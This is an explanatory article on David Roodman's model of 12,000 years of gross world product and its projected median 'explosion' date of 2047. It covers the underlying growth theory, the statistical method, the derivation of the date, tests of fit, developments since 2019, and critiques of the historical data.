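# David Roodman's "Modeling the Human Trajectory" and its projection of economic explosion around 2047

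## What did Roodman study, and why might growth speed up as the economy gets larger?

On 15 June 2020, David Roodman, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), published a blog post, *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, and a draft technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. The post studies the growth since 10,000 BCE of gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. Roodman fitted a model to this record that allows for random departures from the trend. In the model, GWP becomes infinite, with a median date of 2047. Roodman does not expect infinite output. He takes the result as a sign that the model stops working before that point and that the human economy is less stable than the last two centuries of growth suggest.

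In May 2026 Roodman posted the technical paper on the preprint server arXiv with a new abstract. The paper is still dated 15 June 2020, its data still end in 2019, and the median is still 2047. The 2020 abstract opened with questions about history, such as whether the agricultural and industrial revolutions were one-offs. The new one opens with advice from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that forecasters check an "inside view", built from the particulars of a case, against an "outside view", built from how past cases turned out. The inside view of the world economy is that growth settles at 2.5% a year or less this century, because population growth is slowing and catch-up growth in poorer countries will end. Roodman's outside view is the 12,000-year record. The paper's title has included the phrase "outside view" from the start, so the argument has changed more in emphasis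 than in substance. This outside view is unusual because base rates normally come from many similar cases, and there is only one world economy.

### Growth whose rate grows

Roodman estimates that gross world product (GWP) was $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, in 1990 dollars adjusted for purchasing power. By 2019 it was about $74 trillion, so it had doubled between fifteen and sixteen times in 12,000 years. The last doubling took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019, and the earliest must have taken millennia.

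A quantity that grows exponentially has a fixed percentage growth rate. At 2% a year, it doubles about every 35 years, however large it gets. In superexponential growth, the percentage rate rises as the quantity grows. Suppose the rate starts at 2% and increases in proportion to the quantity, so that it is 4% when the quantity has doubled and 8% when it has doubled again. The first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5, and the third 6.25. Because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into 50 years.

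This is a case of hyperbolic growth, for which the general equation is

growth rate of y = s × y^B

Here y is the size of the economy (or population), s is a constant, and B, the scale effect, is the exponent that sets how strongly the growth rate responds to size. If B is 0, the growth rate is always s, so growth is exponential. If B is 1, doubling y doubles the growth rate, as in the example above. If B is 0.55, roughly Roodman's estimate for GWP, doubling y raises the growth rate by 46%, and each doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the one before.

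Under the hyperbolic equation, any B above zero makes y reach infinity at a definite date. As y grows, y^(−B) shrinks by the same amount, s × B, every year. It therefore reaches zero after y₀^(−B) / (s × B) years, where y₀ is the starting size, and at that point y is infinite. A smaller B only postpones the date. In the example that starts at 2%, lowering B from 1 to 0.55 moves the date from 50 years away to 91.

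### Doomsday, and a theory to go with it

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot applied this equation to human population in the journal *Science* in November 1960. As Roodman recounts it, they reasoned that exponential growth requires no contact between groups, because if two separate groups each grow at 2% a year, their total does too. But people copy one another's innovations, and a larger population has more to copy, so its growth rate can rise with its size.

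The three fitted a curve to 24 estimates of past world population, and the curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, gives the formula's doubling times as about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025. Each is roughly half the time then remaining, as expected when B is about 1.

Von Foerster's exact day was a joke, since it was his birthday, the population biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. The fitted date had an error band of five and a half years either way. The day has now passed, with a little over 8 billion people alive. World population stayed fairly close to the curve for some time, and the historian Alan MacEachern, whom Gibbs also interviewed, dates the curve's failure to around 1993. Yet population growth had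 peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, and Roodman notes that the rate had halved by 2020. Population can stay near a fitted curve for decades after its growth rate stops matching the curve's. Cohen says the prediction missed because von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children.

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, extended the population series back to one million BCE and gave the acceleration an economic mechanism. The model takes from Thomas Malthus the idea that whenever income rises above subsistence, population grows until income falls back to that level, so technology determines how many people the land supports. It also assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something regardless of population size, and that everyone can use an invention once it exists. Ten times as many people therefore produce ten times as many inventions,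 so technology's growth rate is proportional to population. Because population keeps pace with technology, population's growth rate is also proportional to its own size, which is the hyperbolic equation with B equal to 1.

Kremer's estimates were near that value. He got 1.03 in one version and 1.22 using data that stop in 1960, before fertility fell worldwide. Roodman used a different statistical method and data from 10,000 BCE to 2019, and his estimate for population is about half of Kremer's 1.03. So the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

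A long historical series cannot by itself show that larger populations cause more invention, because many things rose together over those millennia. Kremer's better test compares societies that had no technological contact with one another. Those that began with more people later had faster technological change and faster population growth. There are few such societies to compare, but the result matches the mechanism's prediction and does not depend on fitting a curve to data over time. Kremer also offered an explanation for the recent slowdown in population growth. If population takes time to respond to better technology, income rises slowly, and once people are rich enough that further income leads to fewer births, population growth falls.

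Roodman's model is based on Kremer's but tracks economic output instead of population, because Roodman considers output a better indicator of the capacity to innovate. Robin Hanson had already modelled output over similarly long periods in 2000, using a series of exponential growth phases.

### Why doubling everything more than doubles output

The whole case for accelerating growth depends on ideas being what economists call nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves it just as available to others. One farmer can use a method of crop rotation without keeping other farmers from using it, which isn't true of a field.

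If the world's workers, machines and skills all doubled, output should double too, because the additional workers could use existing inventions. If technology also doubled, meaning that any given set of inputs yielded twice as much, output would quadruple.

Roodman works through an example of an economy that reinvests in this way each generation. It starts with one unit each of labour, capital, human capital (skills and education) and technology, and produces one unit of output. In the first generation, reinvestment adds one unit to each input. Doubling the three conventional inputs doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output is 2 × 2 = 4. The economy now has four times as much to reinvest, so each input gains four units, rising from 2 to 6, and output becomes 6 × 6 = 36. The table continues the arithmetic for one more generation, and its last column shows the results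 if technology stays at its starting level.

| Generation | Each input, technology included | Output | Output if technology stays at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Second | 6 | 36 | 4 |
| Third | 42 | 1,764 | 8 |

Without technical progress, the economy doubles every generation, which is exponential growth. With it, output grows by a factor of 4, then 9, then 49 in successive generations. The example ignores depreciation and uses made-up investment rates, so the specific numbers aren't meaningful. Growth accelerates because some output is invested in technology, which then increases how much the other inputs produce.

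### Where steady growth comes from

Mainstream growth theory avoids the spiral by leaving out some of these links. In the model that Robert Solow developed in the 1950s, output flows back into capital, so capital is endogenous, meaning that the model itself determines its growth. Labour and technology are exogenous, meaning that they grow at constant rates set outside the model. Adding capital to a given workforce and technology brings diminishing returns, so in the long run output can grow only as fast as those constant rates permit.

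Solow had good reason to want that outcome, because output per person in the United States has grown remarkably steadily since 1820, by an average of 1.7% a year. But the assumption doesn't explain why growth has accelerated over millennia, and taken literally it means that a society's wealth has no effect on how fast its technology improves.

Roodman drops the exemption, so every input, including people and technology, receives a share of output and depreciates. Steady positive growth then almost never occurs, a point Roodman credits to earlier theorists. The one-variable equation shows why, since s × y^B can stay constant while y grows only if B is exactly zero. If B is slightly above zero, growth speeds up without limit, and if B is slightly below zero, growth fades. With several inputs, steady growth requires a matrix of exponents to meet a similarly exact condition, which realistic values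 have no reason to satisfy.

Zero growth is also unstable in Roodman's model. In two simulations, he starts population at 1 and the other three inputs at either 0.03117 or 0.03107, a difference of about a third of one percent. The economy with the higher start barely changes for a long time and then explodes around 1800, while the other sinks into a poverty trap. Roodman picked the higher value to get that date, so the date isn't evidence of anything. The simulations matter because they show how sensitive the outcome is to the starting values.

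So explosion is the normal behaviour of a family of models once every input depends on output. This doesn't show that every input in the real economy depends on output, which is the issue in the next objection.

### If ideas are getting harder to find

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues argued in 2020 that research yields less than it used to. Each gain in computer chip speed, for example, costs more than the last. This would seem to keep growth from speeding up as the economy gets larger, but Roodman replies that a larger economy also has far more to spend on research.

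In the technical paper, Roodman uses a returns parameter to describe how the productivity of research changes as technology advances. If the parameter is zero, a given investment always adds the same amount to technology. At −1, each doubling of technology halves the amount added, and at −3, each doubling cuts it to an eighth. Roodman uses −0.5 for illustration. The estimate is about −3 when the methods of Bloom and colleagues are applied to US data for 1930–2015, with research effort measured in money instead of researchers. With the other illustrative settings unchanged, the modeled economy remains explosive as long as the parameter is above −9.

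That seemingly generous threshold follows from the illustrative model, in which output equals technology times labour, capital and human capital, with each of the last three raised to the power 0.3. If all three grow in step with output, then output (Y) equals technology (A) times Y^0.9, so Y = A^10. A doubling of technology therefore eventually multiplies output, and with it the funds for research, about a thousandfold. Making research eight times less productive would offset only a small part of that increase.

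The tenfold exponent, however, requires population to grow along with output, and the 1960 forecast failed because that relationship did not hold. Roodman's model allows for falling fertility by letting better technology reduce reinvestment in people, but it also raises reinvestment in education by an equal amount, so the two effects cancel in the threshold calculation. If labour instead grows at a rate set outside the model, as in Solow's, while capital, human capital and technology still respond to output, the same algebra makes output proportional to A^2.5 and moves the threshold to about −1.5. An estimate of −3 is then on the stable side, and growth settles at a rate tied to the growth of the workforce. The dispute over explosive growth is therefore largely about whether a richer world can still turn its output into more labour or a substitute for it.

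The economist Charles Jones has proposed that steady growth ultimately comes from population growth, which fits this second version. Roodman finds the proposal sensible but notes that US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while growth in output per person barely changed. Roodman also uses the fitted value of B to infer a returns parameter of about 0.2 for the whole period since 10,000 BCE. The standard error is 0.18, so there is no clear tendency for ideas to become harder to find over that span. But the inference assumes that all the inputs respond to output, so it can't be used to test whether labour still does.

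## How does the model get from 12,000 years of output to the year 2047?

The estimate of B and the year 2047 both come from just 36 figures for GWP, the first for 10,000 BCE and the last for 2019. A third of them fall after 1800. Roodman fits an equation with four unknown numbers to this series, then calculates how long output would take to reach infinity if it kept following the equation from its 2019 level.

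### The output series

Each output figure is an estimate of population multiplied by an estimate of average income. The population estimates come from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) for years up to 1400, from the economic historian Angus Maddison for 1500 to 2010, and from the United Nations after that. Estimates for the earliest periods rest on evidence such as ancient censuses and the number of people a given kind of farming can feed. Roodman quotes McEvedy and Jones as writing that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Published totals rarely differ by more than 30%, but later authors often copied or adjusted earlier ones, so the agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems.

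Maddison also supplies most of the income figures, but before 1500 he covers only the years 1 and 1000. For 10,000 BCE, Roodman uses Maddison's figure for bare subsistence, $400 per person per year. Multiplied by four million people, this gives the series a starting value of $1.6 billion. Between these early dates, he assumes that income rose and fell with population. After 2010, he extends the series with growth rates from the International Monetary Fund.

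| Year | Population (millions) | Income per person (1990 $) | GWP (billions of 1990 $) | Weight in the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 400 | 1.6 | 0.33 |
| 1 CE | 168 | 467 | 78.4 | 0.47 |
| 1000 | 265 | 453 | 120 | 0.71 |
| 1700 | 603 | 658 | 397 | 0.89 |
| 1820 | 1,042 | 712 | 741 | 0.97 |
| 1950 | 2,528 | 2,104 | 5,318 | 1.00 |
| 2019 | 7,620 | 9,663 | 73,640 | 1.00 |

Roodman gives older figures less weight because they are more uncertain. He takes error margins from HYDE, a land-use database for climate modelling, which puts them at ±100% for 10,000 BCE, ±75% for 1 CE, ±25% for 1700 and ±1% from 2000 on. An observation with margin h gets a weight of 1/(1 + 2h²), so the oldest figure counts about a third as much as the newest.

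For most of its length, the output series mainly reflects population. Between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, population grew 42-fold, while income per person grew only 17%. The rule for filling in early incomes is also wrong in places. Historians think incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death because fewer people shared the land, but in this series world income per person falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400.

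The economist Brad De Long had earlier built a GWP series that included an extra fourfold increase between 1800 and 2000 to allow for better and more varied goods. Roodman leaves this adjustment out because goods also improved before 1800, by an amount he can't estimate, and correcting only the last two centuries would exaggerate the acceleration.

### Adding chance to the growth equation

The hyperbolic equation gives a single smooth path from any starting point. Roodman adds random shocks to it:

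dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y) dt + σ·√(Y · Y^(1+B)) dW

Y is GWP in billions of dollars, and dY is the change in it over a very short time, dt. The equation has three parts:

- **s·Y^(1+B)** is growth from reinvestment. Dividing it by Y gives s·Y^B, the familiar hyperbolic growth rate.
- **δ·Y** is depreciation, a loss of the same percentage every year when δ is negative.
- **σ·√(Y · Y^(1+B)) dW** is the effect of chance. dW is a random draw, as likely to be positive as negative and independent of all earlier draws, and σ sets the size of the shocks.

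An equation that combines a steady tendency with continuous random shocks is called a diffusion. One can use it to simulate a history by starting at $1.6 billion, computing the first two terms for a short step, adding a random draw, and repeating from the new level.

Roodman's model includes chance partly because shocks compound. If the growth rate depends on the size of the economy, a plague that shrinks output also slows later growth, and an early invention speeds it up. Kremer's statistical method, nonlinear least squares, misses this effect because it adds a single error to the average growth rate between two observations. The uneven spacing of the data makes the problem worse, since the first two figures are 5,000 years apart and the last two only nine. With continuous shocks, one equation gives the right spread of outcomes for a gap of any length.

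Roodman compared the diffusion method with nonlinear least squares on simulated histories in which the true value of B was 0.552. The diffusion method's estimates had a standard deviation of 0.05, against 0.136 for least squares. He acknowledges that the diffusion method was bound to do better, because the diffusion equation had generated the histories. So the comparison measures the gain in precision if the equation is right, but doesn't test whether it is right.

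Roodman also hoped that adding randomness to the equation would soften the paradox of infinite output, because output might then explode on only some paths.

The random term has its odd-looking form for mathematical convenience. If one tracks X = Y^(−B) instead of Y, the equation becomes

dX = (b·X + c) dt + √(2a·X) dW

where a, b and c are combinations of the original four numbers. The mathematician William Feller solved this equation in 1951, and financial economists later used it to model interest rates. As in the hyperbolic equation, X reaches zero when output becomes infinite. The question of when output explodes therefore turns into the question of when a randomly moving quantity first hits zero, which has an exact answer. With most other random terms, Roodman would have needed heavy simulation just to fit the model.

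The drawback is that B now controls both how fast growth rises with output and how fast the shocks do. At the 2019 level of output, the preferred fit gives yearly growth a standard deviation of about ten percentage points. But in the actual series, yearly growth from 1951 to 2019 stayed between −0.7% (in 2009) and 7.3% (in 1964). Roodman concedes that this inflexibility may misstate how random economic history has been.

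### The preferred fit

For any trial values of s, B, δ and σ, the equation gives the probability of each GWP figure based on the one before it, such as $164 billion in 1100 after $120 billion in 1000. Roodman uses maximum likelihood estimation to find the values that make all 35 steps in the series, weighted and taken together, most probable.

| Quantity | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
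| B (scale effect) | 0.552 | 0.049 |
| s (reinvestment) | 0.000147 | 0.000058 |
| δ (depreciation) | −0.000034 | 0.000127 |
| σ (size of shocks) | 0.00457 | 0.00092 |

The fitting procedure allows B, the scale effect, to be zero or negative, but the estimate is about eleven standard errors above zero. Roodman also fitted a version with s set to zero, which leaves only a constant growth rate and shocks, and the data clearly reject it. So the explosion isn't simply an assumption of the model, although its date depends on assuming that B has the same value from the Stone Age to 2019 and beyond.

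The estimated depreciation rate is close to zero. At that rate, the world would lose about 3% of its productive capacity over a thousand years, though the standard error is nearly four times the estimate. Such a rate would be absurdly low for buildings or machines. Commenting on a similar estimate from a longer series, Roodman suggests that it can make sense if the stock of ideas matters most in the long run.

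With these values, the reinvestment term gives growth of about 0.02% a year in 10,000 BCE, 0.2% in 1000 CE, 0.6% in 1820 and 1.7% in 1950.

When a simulated history starts in 10,000 BCE, the timing of its economic explosion is very uncertain. The median explosion year is 1527, with a standard error of more than 3,000 years. Roodman plots twenty such histories, and one explodes by 3000 BCE while others still haven't by 5000 CE. The estimate of 2047 is far more precise because it starts from the 2019 level of output, when the growth rate in the fitted equation is already high.

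### Working out the date

The first step is to calculate the growth rate that the equation gives for 2019. Raising 73,640 to the power 0.552 gives about 486, and multiplying by 0.000147 gives 0.071, or 7.1% a year. Actual growth that year was 2.9%. The equation uses only the level of output, not recent growth rates.

Without shocks, and ignoring the negligible depreciation, the wait until infinite output is 1 divided by B times the growth rate:

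1 / (0.552 × 0.071) ≈ 25 years

That would put the explosion in about 2044. Shocks delay it because a percentage loss outweighs an equal percentage gain. An economy that shrinks by 10% and then grows by 10% ends up 1% smaller. With shocks of the estimated size, this effect lowers typical growth in 2019 by about half a percentage point, to 6.6%. The same division then gives about 27 years.

The exact median comes from a formula in the appendix of Roodman's paper:

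t = −(1/b) × ln(1 − b·X₀ / (a·G))

Here X₀ is 73,640^(−0.552), or about 0.00206. The fit gives a ≈ 0.00000318 and b ≈ 0.0000186. G is the median of a gamma distribution, a standard bell-like curve with a longer right tail, whose shape parameter in this fit is 23.78, and it comes to about 23.4. Because b is so small, the formula reduces almost exactly to

t ≈ X₀ / (a·G) = 0.00206 / (0.00000318 × 23.4) ≈ 28 years

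and 28 years from 2019 is 2047. (The main text of the paper prints Y₀ where the appendix has X₀. Anyone checking the date needs the appendix version, since the other one gives no answer at all.)

If the fitted equation is right, practically every path explodes, despite the hope that randomness would make explosion merely possible. Starting from 2019, the chance that a path never explodes is about 10^−69. To avoid explosion, output would have to fall to around $69 million a year, roughly a millionth of GWP in 2019, where depreciation would outweigh reinvestment. The exact probability means little because its standard error is almost fifty times as large as the estimate.

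### What "±16 years" measures

Roodman gives the median a 95% confidence range of ±16 years, from 2031 to 2063. The 16-year margin is about twice the standard error of eight years. The range describes how precisely the data determine the median, not the span that contains 95% of the explosion dates. If history ran again under the same equation, it would produce different GWP figures, slightly different estimates of s, B, δ and σ, and a different median.

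Even someone who knew those four numbers perfectly could not predict the year, because the future shocks would still be unknown. The appendix formula also gives the spread that these shocks cause. Replacing the median G with its 95th and 5th percentiles, about 32.3 and 16.4, gives waits of 20 and 40 years. So with the parameters held fixed, 90% of paths explode between about 2039 and 2059. Roodman does not report this range, but it follows from his formula and published estimates. The range extends further after 2047 than before because a run of bad shocks also lowers the growth rate that follows.

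A range for the explosion date has to include both kinds of uncertainty. If they are treated as independent and roughly normal, 90% of explosion dates fall between about 2030 and 2065. This is a rough calculation, and Roodman doesn't give such a range, although his charts of simulated futures include both kinds of uncertainty. Roodman notes that the charts don't account for doubt about whether the equation has the right structure.

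### Four samples and four dates

The year 2047 is one of four medians in the paper, one for each version of the data. Roodman fitted the same equation with and without data from before 10,000 BCE, and with figures for either every year or every tenth year after 1950. The versions with ten-year spacing also include the figure for 2019.

| Data begin in | Figures after 1950 | Steps in the series | B | Median explosion year | Standard error (years) |
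|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million BCE | Yearly | 100 | 0.518 | 2060 | 9 |
| 1 million BCE | Ten-yearly | 38 | 0.630 | 2041 | 7 |
| 10,000 BCE | Yearly | 97 | 0.429 | 2073 | 14 |
| 10,000 BCE | Ten-yearly | 35 | 0.552 | 2047 | 8 |

Roodman says only that he "mildly" prefers the last, but the case for starting in 10,000 BCE seems fairly strong. The longer series adds just three points, for one million, 300,000 and 25,000 BCE, with populations from a 1960 article by the ecologist Edward Deevey. The first two predate the emergence of language, which Roodman places 40,000–50,000 years ago. Before language, a new technique may have spread no faster than its inventors' descendants, so there is little reason to expect the same parameters to fit both periods.

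The longer series also makes human history look like a fluke. In the fit with yearly data, an economy starting in one million BCE has a 98% chance of never exploding, and only one of 99 simulated histories took off. Roodman says this could in principle be correct, since people can only study the question in a world where the takeoff happened. But he thinks the model is surely incomplete, and that it may be unrealistic to apply the same parameter values before and after language emerged.

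Thinning the data after 1950 is harder to justify, and it matters more. It brings the median forward by 19 years in the longer series and by 26 in the shorter one. If the equation were exactly right, thinning would be unnecessary, because the method already allows for the spacing of the observations. Roodman worries about business cycles, in which output grows quickly from its low after a recession and slowly from its high after a boom. The equation doesn't model these swings around a trend, so in yearly data they look like evidence that growth falls as output rises. Since the yearly data exist only for the recent period, when output is at its highest, this would push the estimate of B down.

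That explanation is plausible, but there is probably another one. B also governs how shocks grow with output, and a lower B better fits the small fluctuations in the yearly data since 1950. If so, the yearly figures are evidence of a real fault in the equation, and dropping most of them would hide it. The fit that gives 2073 implies growth of about 4.4% in 2019, which is too high but much closer to the actual 2.9% than the 7.1% implied by the fit that gives 2047.

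## How well does the model fit the record, especially since 1950?

Roodman's preferred fit misses actual growth in 2019 by about four percentage points, but its fit over the whole 12,000 years looks impressive. When Roodman simulated 10,000 histories from the output level of 10,000 BCE, the real series stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. The data lie close to a straight line when output is plotted against the years remaining until 2047, with both on logarithmic scales, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as only small deviations from it. An exponential growth model fits far worse. The test statistic for comparing the two models is 61.7, and any value above 3.8 would count against exponential growth at the usual 5% level.

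These tests are fairly easy to pass. The simulated histories vary enormously, and Roodman estimated the equation from the same history he compared them with, so that history should fall near their middle. The chart's output scale spans nearly five powers of ten, so a 25% shortfall in output takes up less than 3% of its height. Hardly anyone believes that the world economy has grown at a constant rate since the Stone Age.

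### Testing one step at a time

A harder test is to check each observation separately. Given output of $397 billion in 1700, the fitted equation implies a range of possible values for 1820, and Roodman finds the percentile at which the actual figure of $741 billion falls. He does this for all 35 steps in the series. If the equation is right, the percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100, and each should be independent of the one before.

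The preferred fit passes the test for evenness (p = 0.489), meaning that a correct model would produce percentiles at least this uneven about half the time. Roodman cautions that it may pass only because 35 steps are too few to reveal a problem. The fit fails the test for serial correlation (p = 0.007), which checks whether neighbouring percentiles are related. The two fits that use yearly data after 1950 fail both tests.

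The percentiles follow a pattern, climbing through 1820, 1870 and 1913 and then falling with every observation after 1960. To avoid judging the past with parameters estimated from later events, Roodman also refit the equation for each observation using only earlier data. In this version, output in 1820 is at the 95th percentile of the range predicted from data through 1700. The values for 1870 and 1913 are also above the 90th, even though by then the fit included the early industrial revolution. This version has 14 percentiles, and if they were independent, three in a row above the 90th would occur only about 1% of the time. The last four, from 1990 to 2019, are all low. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than earlier history implied.

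Real departures from the trend last for decades, while the shocks in the equation are independent from one moment to the next. The standard error of eight years on the projected date assumes this independence. When errors come in long runs, 35 steps contain less information than 35 independent ones would, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

The model fits imperfectly partly because total output combines population and income per person, which have very different histories. Roodman tried the same equation on each. For population, the median explosion year moves from 2047 to 2175, presumably because fertility has fallen worldwide. For income per person, the estimate of B is 1.70, and a typical simulation that starts in 10,000 BCE explodes by about 6800 BCE. An equation with one variable can't easily produce thousands of years of nearly flat incomes followed by a sudden rise. It does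 better on total output because population was already growing during the long period when incomes were not.

### Too slow, then too fast

The table below compares the growth rate that the preferred fit implies at the start of each period with the actual average rate over that period. The figures are calculated from Roodman's parameter estimates and output series, which is extended to 2026 with later growth data. The last column gives the median explosion year, using his formula with output at the start of each period and the same parameters throughout.

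| Start of period | Growth implied by the fit | Actual average growth until the next row | Median explosion year from that output level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 1.7% | 4.7% | 2068 |
| 1960 | 2.2% | 5.0% | 2052 |
| 1970 | 2.8% | 3.8% | 2040 |
| 1980 | 3.5% | 3.1% | 2037 |
| 1990 | 4.1% | 3.1% | 2038 |
| 2000 | 4.9% | 3.9% | 2041 |
| 2010 | 6.0% | 3.6% | 2043 |
| 2019 | 7.1% | 3.0% | 2047 |
| 2026 | 8.0% | – | 2051 |

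During the postwar boom, the world economy grew more than twice as fast as the fitted equation implies. Since about 1980 it has grown more slowly than implied, and the gap has widened almost every decade. The table slightly understates the recent gap because growth in the fitted equation also speeds up within each period.

The model's errors partly offset each other, which helps explain why its fit looks so good on the long-run chart. Growth in the 1950s and 1960s put output well above the fitted path and moved the implied date of the explosion almost three decades earlier. Slower growth since then has moved it about 14 years later. The 2047 date comes from doing this calculation with data through 2019.

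Output has grown more slowly because growth in both population and income per person has slowed. Population growth fell from 2.0% a year in the 1960s to 1.2% from 2010 to 2019, while growth in income per person fell from 3.0% to 2.4%. Slower population growth accounts for a little over half of the fall in output growth.

Roodman points out that history contains other slowdowns, and that each ended in a burst of innovation. Some in his series were long. Output fell from $198 billion in 1200 to $190 billion in 1400, while the fit implies growth of nearly 0.3% a year over that period. Anyone who had declared the acceleration over in 1400 would have been wrong. But much of that pause was due to the Black Death, which was temporary. The present slowdown comes largely from people choosing to have fewer children as they get richer, and there is no obvious reason for that to reverse by itself.

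### The years since 2019

Roodman's data end just before the pandemic, but growth rates from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) can extend the series to 2026. According to the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), published in April, world output shrank by 2.7% in 2020 and grew by 6.7% in 2021. Growth has since been between 3.1% and 3.8% a year, with 3.1% forecast for 2026. That is the same as the IMF's October forecast, which ABC News reported in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

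Applying these growth rates to the 2019 figure gives output of about $90 trillion in 2026, in 1990 dollars. The median path of the preferred fit reaches roughly $120 trillion that year, so actual output is about a quarter lower after only seven years.

The model allows for a shortfall of this size. Actual output is at about the 16th percentile of the paths that start in 2019. The range of paths is this wide because the fitted shocks have a standard deviation of about ten percentage points a year. If it were two points, which is much closer to the postwar record, the shortfall would be more than five standard deviations. The years since 2019 are therefore consistent with the model, but shocks this large make it hard to refute. Those years also add a fifth low reading to the four that Roodman found.

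Applying the median formula to output in 2026, with unchanged parameters, gives a wait of about 25 years and a median explosion year of about 2051. That is only four years later than the original projection, although output grew at less than half the implied rate over the previous seven years. The wait depends only on the level of output, raised to the power −0.55, so a 23% increase in output shortens it by 11%, or about three years. The projected date therefore moved later by the seven years that passed minus those three.

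This also means the projected date can keep receding. If the world economy grew by 3% a year until 2047, the formula would then give a median explosion date of about 2065. The wait would keep shrinking but never reach zero, so a small slip in the date doesn't show that the projection is on course. The growth rate is a better guide. The fit now implies growth of 8% a year, while the IMF's April forecast for 2031 is 3.1%.

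Re-estimating the parameters with the new data would probably make the projected date even later, as adding recent data did before. When Roodman ended the preferred series in 2000, he got a B of 0.595 and a median of 2031. Adding observations for 2010 and 2019 lowered B to 0.552 and moved the median to 2047, a shift of 16 years, or twice the standard error.

### How much depends on the ancient figures?

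Errors in the ancient data have a much smaller effect on the date. To test this, Roodman rescaled the whole series in proportion to its estimated uncertainty. In one version, he cut the figure for 10,000 BCE by 63% and later figures by progressively less, down to 1% for the most recent. The estimate of B fell to 0.492, and the median explosion year moved from 2047 to 2050. In the other, he raised the figures, multiplying the oldest by 2.7, and got a B of 0.616 and a median of 2043.

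Roodman also fitted the model to Brad De Long's output series, which uses different income estimates and ends in 2000. The median explosion year is 2022 with De Long's series, compared with 2031 when Roodman's own series is also cut off in 2000. De Long's extra fourfold increase in output after 1800 probably explains part of the difference. Since 2022 has passed without an explosion, this version has fared worse than the preferred one.

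The early population figures come from McEvedy and Jones's 1978 atlas, which the economic historian Timothy Guinnane criticizes in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*. He argues that for most countries, the atlas's figures for years before 1500 are little more than guesses, as are many later ones, and that studies relying on it miss everything researchers have learned since. He also objects that the atlas often infers a country's population from its authors' view of that country's economy. If so, using the figures to study how population and the economy grow together is partly circular.

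Roodman's checks don't fully answer this. His rescaling moves all the old figures in the same direction, by amounts that change smoothly over time, so it doesn't test for a large error at one date. De Long's series uses different income estimates but takes its early population figures from Kremer, who took them from the same atlas. In Roodman's favour, he needs only world totals, while Guinnane's criticism is mainly about individual countries. Errors for different countries partly cancel in a total, unless the same assumptions produced them.

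A large error in the population estimate for 1 CE could greatly change the shape of early growth. In Roodman's data, population doubles about every 1,850 years between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, and about every 1,100 years from then until 1500. If the population in 1 CE was one and a half times the accepted figure, it grew slightly more slowly in the later period than in the earlier one. Growth in total output would still speed up a little, but only because income per person in Roodman's series rises from $467 to $625. Roodman's margin of error for 1 CE is ±75%, which easily covers an error of that size.

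If the equation is right, bad ancient data don't cast much doubt on the projected date, because modern observations and the current level of output largely determine that date. But the bad data are a strong reason to doubt that the record before 1500 supports the equation at all.

### One acceleration or several eras?

If early growth did not accelerate, history might be better described as a few long periods, each with its own steady growth rate. Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) models the last two million years this way. Hanson adds together several exponential processes, all present from the beginning. The faster ones start out tiny, so each adds little to the total until it overtakes the one before. These takeovers are the transitions to farming and to industry, and the growth rate is roughly constant between them.

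Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) compared this kind of account with the hyperbolic one, using several sets of historical and archaeological data. He found "very little empirical support" for the claim that growth had risen in proportion to the size of the economy since the start of farming. Growth clearly sped up around the industrial revolution, but a one-off transition explains this at least as well. The population figures that Kremer uses for 10,000 to 400 BCE seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. The better-grounded data sets were, if anything, weak evidence against hyperbolic growth, though Garfinkel's main conclusion was that nobody knows much about growth rates before the modern period. He also noted that Roodman's paper mostly tests hyperbolic growth against a constant rate throughout history, so its rejection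 of exponential growth is little evidence against a series of eras.

Roodman replied that Garfinkel was mainly testing whether B equals 1, as Kremer had found, when the important question is whether B is above zero, which is enough for an explosion. He is right about the mathematics, and asking only whether B is above zero makes the hyperbolic account harder to reject. But the ancient data are no more informative on that question, because a weaker acceleration is also harder to tell apart from none.

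In a long reply to Garfinkel's essay, one commenter accepted that the figures for 1 to 1500 CE are too noisy to show acceleration, but still favoured the continuous hyperbolic model over one with three separate eras. The commenter argued that three eras require at least three growth rates and two transition dates, and that a model with that much freedom should fit better than Roodman's. Different data sets also put the breaks in different places, as one would expect if people were reading breaks into random variation. Discarding the medieval figures also removes some evidence against the hyperbolic model, because growth in that period was slower than the model predicts.

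The same reply argued that constant eras fit the data since 1500 terribly, and Roodman's series supports this. Output grew by about 0.2% a year from 1500 to 1700, 0.5% from 1700 to 1820, 0.8% from 1820 to 1870 and 2.1% from 1870 to 1913. Growth dipped to 1.8% between 1913 and 1950, then reached 4.9% from 1950 to 1973. This rise is far too gradual for a single jump between two constant rates. But growth has averaged only 3.4% since 1973, so a transition that took more than two centuries and then ended fits the whole period better than an acceleration that is still under way.

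The two accounts may also be more similar than they seem. A commenter in the discussion suggested that growth is continuous within each region or industry, and that the world total appears to jump when a small, fast-growing part of the economy becomes a large one. Hanson's sum of exponentials works in much the same way.

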